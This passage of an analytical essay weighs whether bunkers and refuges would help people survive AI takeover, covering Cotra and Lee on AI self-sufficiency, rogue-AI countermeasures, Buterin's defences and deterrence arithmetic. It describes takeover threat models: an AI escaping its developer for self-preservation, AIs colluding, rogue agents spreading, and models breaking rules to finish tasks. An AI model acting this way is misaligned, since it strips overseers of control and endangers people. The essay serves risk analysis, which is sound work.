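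Current evidence partly supports Turchin and Green on pandemics, since researchers now take AI-assisted attacks seriously. It is a much weaker answer to Beckstead's objection that people outside the refuges would probably survive too. The case for refuges is stronger for these disasters than for a superintelligence, but refuges would probably be decisive in only a small share of them.

### The bunker at OpenAI

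In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told new researchers at the company, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The journalist Karen Hao describes the meeting in *Empire of AI* (2025). According to an extract that Slashdot reproduces, Sutskever had begun a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher had interrupted to ask what he meant.

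*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that Sutskever thought governments would surely want such a powerful technology, and that he told staff that going into the bunker would be optional. On this reading, the bunker was meant to protect people from human conflict over AGI rather than from the AI itself, since other countries might try to kidnap or kill those who knew how to build it.

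This reading is plausible but uncertain. The line about governments is in Hao's words, not a direct quotation, and neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered Hetzner and Ivanova's request for comment. One researcher at the meeting told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", which suggests he may have had something larger in mind. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* adds that it is unclear whom he meant by "we".

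A bunker for this purpose would have to resist soldiers and saboteurs for weeks or months, until the conflict ended or a friendly government sent help. It would also be a more attractive target than a refuge for farmers, because its residents would be the people the attackers wanted. It could save their lives without meeting Beckstead's condition that residents help civilisation recover in a way others could not.

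Other technology executives mostly say that their shelters are for something else or are not bunkers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that he had "structures" but no bunker. According to Business Insider, he added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." In a later podcast interview, reported by Sarkari Forms, he said a bunker had been on his mind because people were dropping bombs again, and "not because of AI". Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* presents Altman's supplies as preparation for an AI disaster. But the list he gave *The New Yorker* in 2016 included potassium iodide, antibiotics and gas masks, which are useful against fallout, infection and poison gas.

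Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his compound in Hawaii. He told an interviewer it was "just like a little shelter", and the BBC reports that he flatly denied building a doomsday bunker. Fortune (2024) describes Wired's reporting that separate crews worked on different parts of the compound and could not discuss their work with each other, though some of them talked to reporters.

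These statements are weak evidence about what would work, since executives have reasons to play down both their fears and their bunkers. Still, the statements fit the view that private shelters are for human conflict and ordinary disasters. Even in those cases, a shelter may not protect its owner. A former bodyguard of one billionaire told a BBC journalist that, in a real emergency, the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker for themselves.

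## Partial takeovers, and what refuges could do in them

In a partial takeover, people or other AIs can still resist, so people in a refuge have better prospects than in a full one. An AI that is still fighting opponents may not be able to spend years searching for hidden groups, and the residents may have allies outside they can help. How much a refuge helps depends on why the takeover is incomplete and how long it stays that way.

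### An AI that still needs people

RAND listed AIs' ability to keep going without people among the requirements for extinction. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, has proposed a milestone for this ability: a self-sufficient AI population, with enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she wrote that AIs clearly could not yet do this. She thinks they might within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

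The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need humans for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots work well on a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon, but they are still uncommon. He thinks humanoid robots have poor hands and break down too often. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

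Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled that every year, they would be making about 10 million a year after a decade. Lee accepts that production can grow predictably once it starts, but a robot that wears out in a week would still not replace a worker.

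They also disagree about how many people an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are in mines, in forests and on telephone poles all over the world.

An AI that needs people might still control them. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarises, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, similarly imagines superintelligences coaching unskilled builders through their phones. If the workers obey, the takeover is complete even though the AI depends on them. The AI would keep many people alive for its own purposes, and a bunker would add little to their chances of survival.

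Dependence therefore limits an AI only if enough of the people it needs can refuse to work. A refuge might help them refuse. If the few thousand engineers who know how to run the most advanced chip factories went into hiding, the AI would lose knowledge it could not quickly replace. But it would have a much stronger reason to search for them than for Hanson's hunter-gatherers, although it would need them alive.

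### Rivals and governments

An AI might also attack before it is strong enough to win. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that wants a more capable successor but can't reliably give it the same goals. The AI decides that building a successor is too risky, so it escapes from its developer and tries to secure its own survival. Several employees warn the public, and an open conflict begins. An opponent of roughly human ability would be much worse than a superintelligence at finding and opening bunkers.

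Other AIs might oppose a takeover because it would end their chances of getting what they want. They might instead share the world with the attacker, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Humans benefit from rivalry between AIs only if at least one side needs their help or cares what happens to them.

Governments could also intervene early. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence and concerns competition between states. Sabotage could also stop a misaligned AI inside such a project, but only if the rivals noticed the project in time and could still damage it.

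Officials may not know at first that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and have spread around the world, taking over factories.

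The players wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had, and they did not think they could do both. Many said that by the time they knew the truth, the agents might have spread too far for any effective response. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for utilities, better ways to trace an attack and a plan written in advance. The players were experienced, but four role-playing sessions cannot show how a real crisis would go.

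A bunker could not have solved the problem in the exercise, nor would one help with the misbehaviour that researchers see in present systems. The models in *Instrumental Choices* sometimes broke rules to finish a task, but they did so inside computer systems, where access controls, monitoring and a working off switch matter.

### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He considers damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. Other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear first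 strike, the internet has too many alternative routes, and the specialised programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control. His main advice is to plan with other countries beforehand and, above all, to prevent the situation.

Vermeer's analysis leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. These could be more useful in a partial takeover, when the AI still depends on particular buildings. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise advises developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

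Any drastic measure must also hurt the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it. Modern societies need electricity and the internet for water, food deliveries and medical care, so a government might hesitate to shut down the power grid or the internet even to stop an AI. Sites with their own power, supplies and paper records could reduce the harm from a shutdown. They would not have to be secret or deep underground, and an ordinary hospital that could run for a month without the grid would help more than a hidden mine.

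RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful about safeguards that people build before a crisis. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence as it tried to do harm would also protect against a rogue state or an AI company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Whether anyone can build such defences is still an open question, since the limits set by physics may be far above what human defenders can cope with.

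### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* makes killing everyone look too easy. In the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

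He starts with disease, the main weapon in the scenario. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by half as much again. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates the combined reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak dies out once that number falls below one. An eighteenfold reduction lowers it to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold reduction leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8, so the claim holds only near the top of his range. The threefold reduction would also not apply to a disease that the tests missed. To detect such diseases, Buterin proposes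 equipment that continuously reads the genetic material in the environment and flags unfamiliar viruses, which would make a silent worldwide infection much harder.

He accepts that these measures would not protect against mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules that human immune systems might not recognise. But he thinks neither could kill nearly everyone at once, as the scenario's weapons do, and that it would be easier to see how to defend against them.

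Three conditions must hold for such defences to save more than a small community of enthusiasts:

- local authorities that the hostile AI does not control run physical security;
- the AI cannot hack all the defences at once;
- it does not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the condition about local authorities may or may not hold, depending on whether governments hand their security to one large supplier. He is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would have a great advantage, but developers with similar tools can find the flaws in their software before they release it. He expects some bugs to remain in unimportant programs, and where people cannot specify exactly what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million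 superintelligent programmers could not write secure code for those systems, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes.

To counter persuasion, he would give people their own AIs to check what they are told. Getting everyone to use one would take too long under the scenario's timetable, so he would start with politicians, officials and key employees. A superintelligence trying to persuade one of them would then face a person advised by a slightly less capable AI.

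The argument needs all three conditions to hold. If each has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is only 34%. Defenders' AIs would also normally have to obey the law, while a rogue AI could break into any computer. In *AI 2027*, the second-strongest AI makes a deal with the strongest, so people who asked the second-strongest to design their air filters might get filters that failed on the day of the attack.

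Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general doubt in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum copy of the essay, though he said it before reading the essay. If defensive AI tends to stay ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged? He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down the laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest massively in defences. This is a fair objection to the claim that defences will appear in time, but it doesn't show that they would fail if people built them.

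Kokotajlo seems to have accepted part of the argument. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a forum user's alternative scenario, reports that he agreed slower progress would allow more defensive technology and challenged Buterin to write his own account of what would happen. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Buterin had recommended both a slower pace and a wider spread of technology a year earlier.

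### When a partial failure deters an attack

Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous and that people would not win it cleanly. But he thinks they may not need to, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that would probably fail in part.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI expects to get 90% of what it wants if it leaves things as they are. A successful attack would give it 100%, while one that left enough people and machines to fight back would reduce it to 40%. If q is the chance of success, it gains by attacking only if

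100q + 40(1 − q) > 90

which requires q to be above 83%. Defences that cut its chance of success from 95% to 75% would be enough to deter it, although an attack would still succeed three times in four. An AI that expected only 50% from the present arrangement would attack if its chance of success were above 17%, and the same defences would not stop it.

Deterrence of this kind works best on an AI that is already comfortable, and badly on one that expects its developers to replace it next month, like the AI in the forum post that dares not build a successor. It also works only if the AI would lose something by some people surviving. The 40% in this example would hardly change if a few hundred people survived in a mine, but it would change a lot if millions survived with working factories and friendly AIs.

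Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" over ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because he worries that an AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. A refuge is a defence of the first kind, but it has room for very few people.

### Shelters and masks against engineered disease

Respirators and clean indoor air could protect many more. *The Four Pillars* sets out a strategy that Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy developed for surviving even the most sophisticated engineered diseases. The strategy combines protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early-warning systems that can detect any pathogen, and the rapid development of medical treatments. Such general defences are useful because a defence designed for one known disease could easily fail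 against the next. Scientists in the Soviet weapons programme, for example, tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic.

According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Snyder-Beattie, his team thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, and that some of the measures could be surprisingly cheap. These estimates come from people who fund this work, and nobody has tested the plan against a real attack. The physical reasoning behind the barriers is still strong, because a filter that stops particles of a given size stops them whether the virus inside evolved naturally or was designed by an AI.

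Sealed shelters use the same principle for a smaller group. The materials for a simple one might cost as little as $10,000 a person, or about $1 million for a hundred people. If a good reusable respirator costs $100, the same money would buy 10,000 of them. The shelter probably protects each resident better, especially against something that persists in the soil for years. But people with respirators can keep running the power stations, farms and hospitals that the two sides are fighting over in a partial takeover.

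Masks and shelters would not be enough if an AI attacked with a disease and then with drones, but they would give more time to people who could shoot down the drones or switch off the systems controlling them.

### Leaders, weapons and the means to rebuild

A refuge could keep decision-makers alive, protect the means to retaliate, or preserve people who can rebuild. These jobs call for very different sites, though planners sometimes treat them as the same job.

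To give orders that can be carried out, leaders in a bunker need working forces and utilities, and communications the AI has not broken into. People outside must be able to tell real orders from forged ones, since an AI could imitate a president's voice. Codes printed on paper beforehand might help. The bunker has to last for weeks or months rather than decades, but its occupants have to transmit, and each transmission could reveal where they are. Leaders also need to know who attacked them, as the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise found. A surviving president who blamed the wrong country could make matters much worse.

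Retaliation requires weapons that would survive an attack and a target the AI values. Nuclear submarines were built to survive an attack and strike back, so crews that the AI failed to find could, unlike farmers in a refuge, threaten data centres, chip factories or power stations. For this threat to deter the AI, it would have to know that the submarines existed, though not where they were, and believe that their crews would fire and that it could not hack the weapons.

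The threat of retaliation weakens as the AI spreads. An AI with one irreplaceable chip factory has a lot to lose, while one with copies and factories on every continent could accept the damage. Many of the targets would also be in or near cities, so retaliation might kill more people than it saved. And a force ready to strike an AI could start a war by mistake, like any other nuclear force. Submarines could deter an AI from extending a partial takeover, but they would be a poor way to reverse a full one.

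A group kept for recovery needs years of food, a range of skills and enough people to form a lasting population. It should stay hidden and have no weapons or government links that might attract attention. Housing it in the leaders' bunker would give the AI another reason to attack it. The group cannot defeat the AI itself, so it can rebuild only if somebody else does or the AI stops working. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a catastrophe that prevents long-term recovery as a cause of extinction, even if it does not kill everybody at once.

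### Why delay is not enough

A partial takeover probably does not stay partial for long. Either people reverse it or the AI completes it. Let r be the chance per year that they reverse it and c the chance per year that the AI completes it, both constant. As in the earlier race between a refuge and the threat outside, the chance that people win in the end is

r / (r + c)

If r is 10% and c is 40%, the chance of winning is 20%. A bunker that keeps a capable government working and doubles r to 20% raises that chance to 33%. Halving c, perhaps by keeping chip engineers out of the AI's reach, has the same effect. A refuge that keeps its residents alive but changes neither number leaves the chance at 20%. If nobody can fight back, r and the chance of winning are both zero, even if the residents have plenty of food.

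Waiting may even help the AI. Under Cotra's assumptions about robots, the number of jobs for which it no longer needs people could double each year, but under Lee's the resistance might have decades. Leaders who planned to spend the first five years underground would be relying on Lee's assumptions.

### How the value of refuges depends on the outcome

A rough calculation can combine these possibilities. Suppose a serious AI disaster takes one of four forms: a full takeover, a partial takeover, an AI-driven war or pandemic without a takeover, or a mild accident. For each form, the *gain* is the number of percentage points by which a refuge programme raises the chance that humanity survives and rebuilds under its own control. All the figures are invented.

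The gain is 0.1 points for a full takeover, which allows for the chance that the AI later breaks down. It is 2 points for a partial takeover, zero for a mild accident, and 0.5 for a war or pandemic, because people outside the refuges would probably survive those anyway. The table shows three people's estimates of how likely each form is, and the last row shows the sum of each probability multiplied by its gain.

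| Form of disaster | Gain from refuges (points) | Pessimist | Undecided | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | 0.1 | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| Partial takeover | 2 | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| War or pandemic | 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Mild accident | 0 | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| **Total gain (points)** | | **0.23** | **0.65** | **0.33** |

For the pessimist, for example, the total is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.23

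The undecided person has the most reason to build refuges, because the pessimist expects mostly overkill and the optimist mostly underkill. Each total assumes that a disaster happens, so the expected gain is the total multiplied by the chance of a disaster. If that chance is 10%, the undecided person's gain falls from 0.65 points to 0.065.

Partial takeovers account for much of the benefit in every column. In the pessimist's column, they make up only 5% of disasters but 43% of the total gain. The 2-point gain for partial takeovers assumes that survivors can help reverse them. If they can't, and the gain is only 0.2 points, the totals fall to 0.14, 0.20 and 0.15, and the choice between the three views makes little difference.

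The pessimist could do much more good by making a full takeover less likely. Suppose that, without refuges, humanity regains control after half of all partial takeovers and almost no full ones. If defences turned an eighth of the full takeovers the pessimist expects into partial ones, 10 percentage points would move from the first row to the second. The chance of recovery would rise by about 5 points, more than twenty times what the refuges add.
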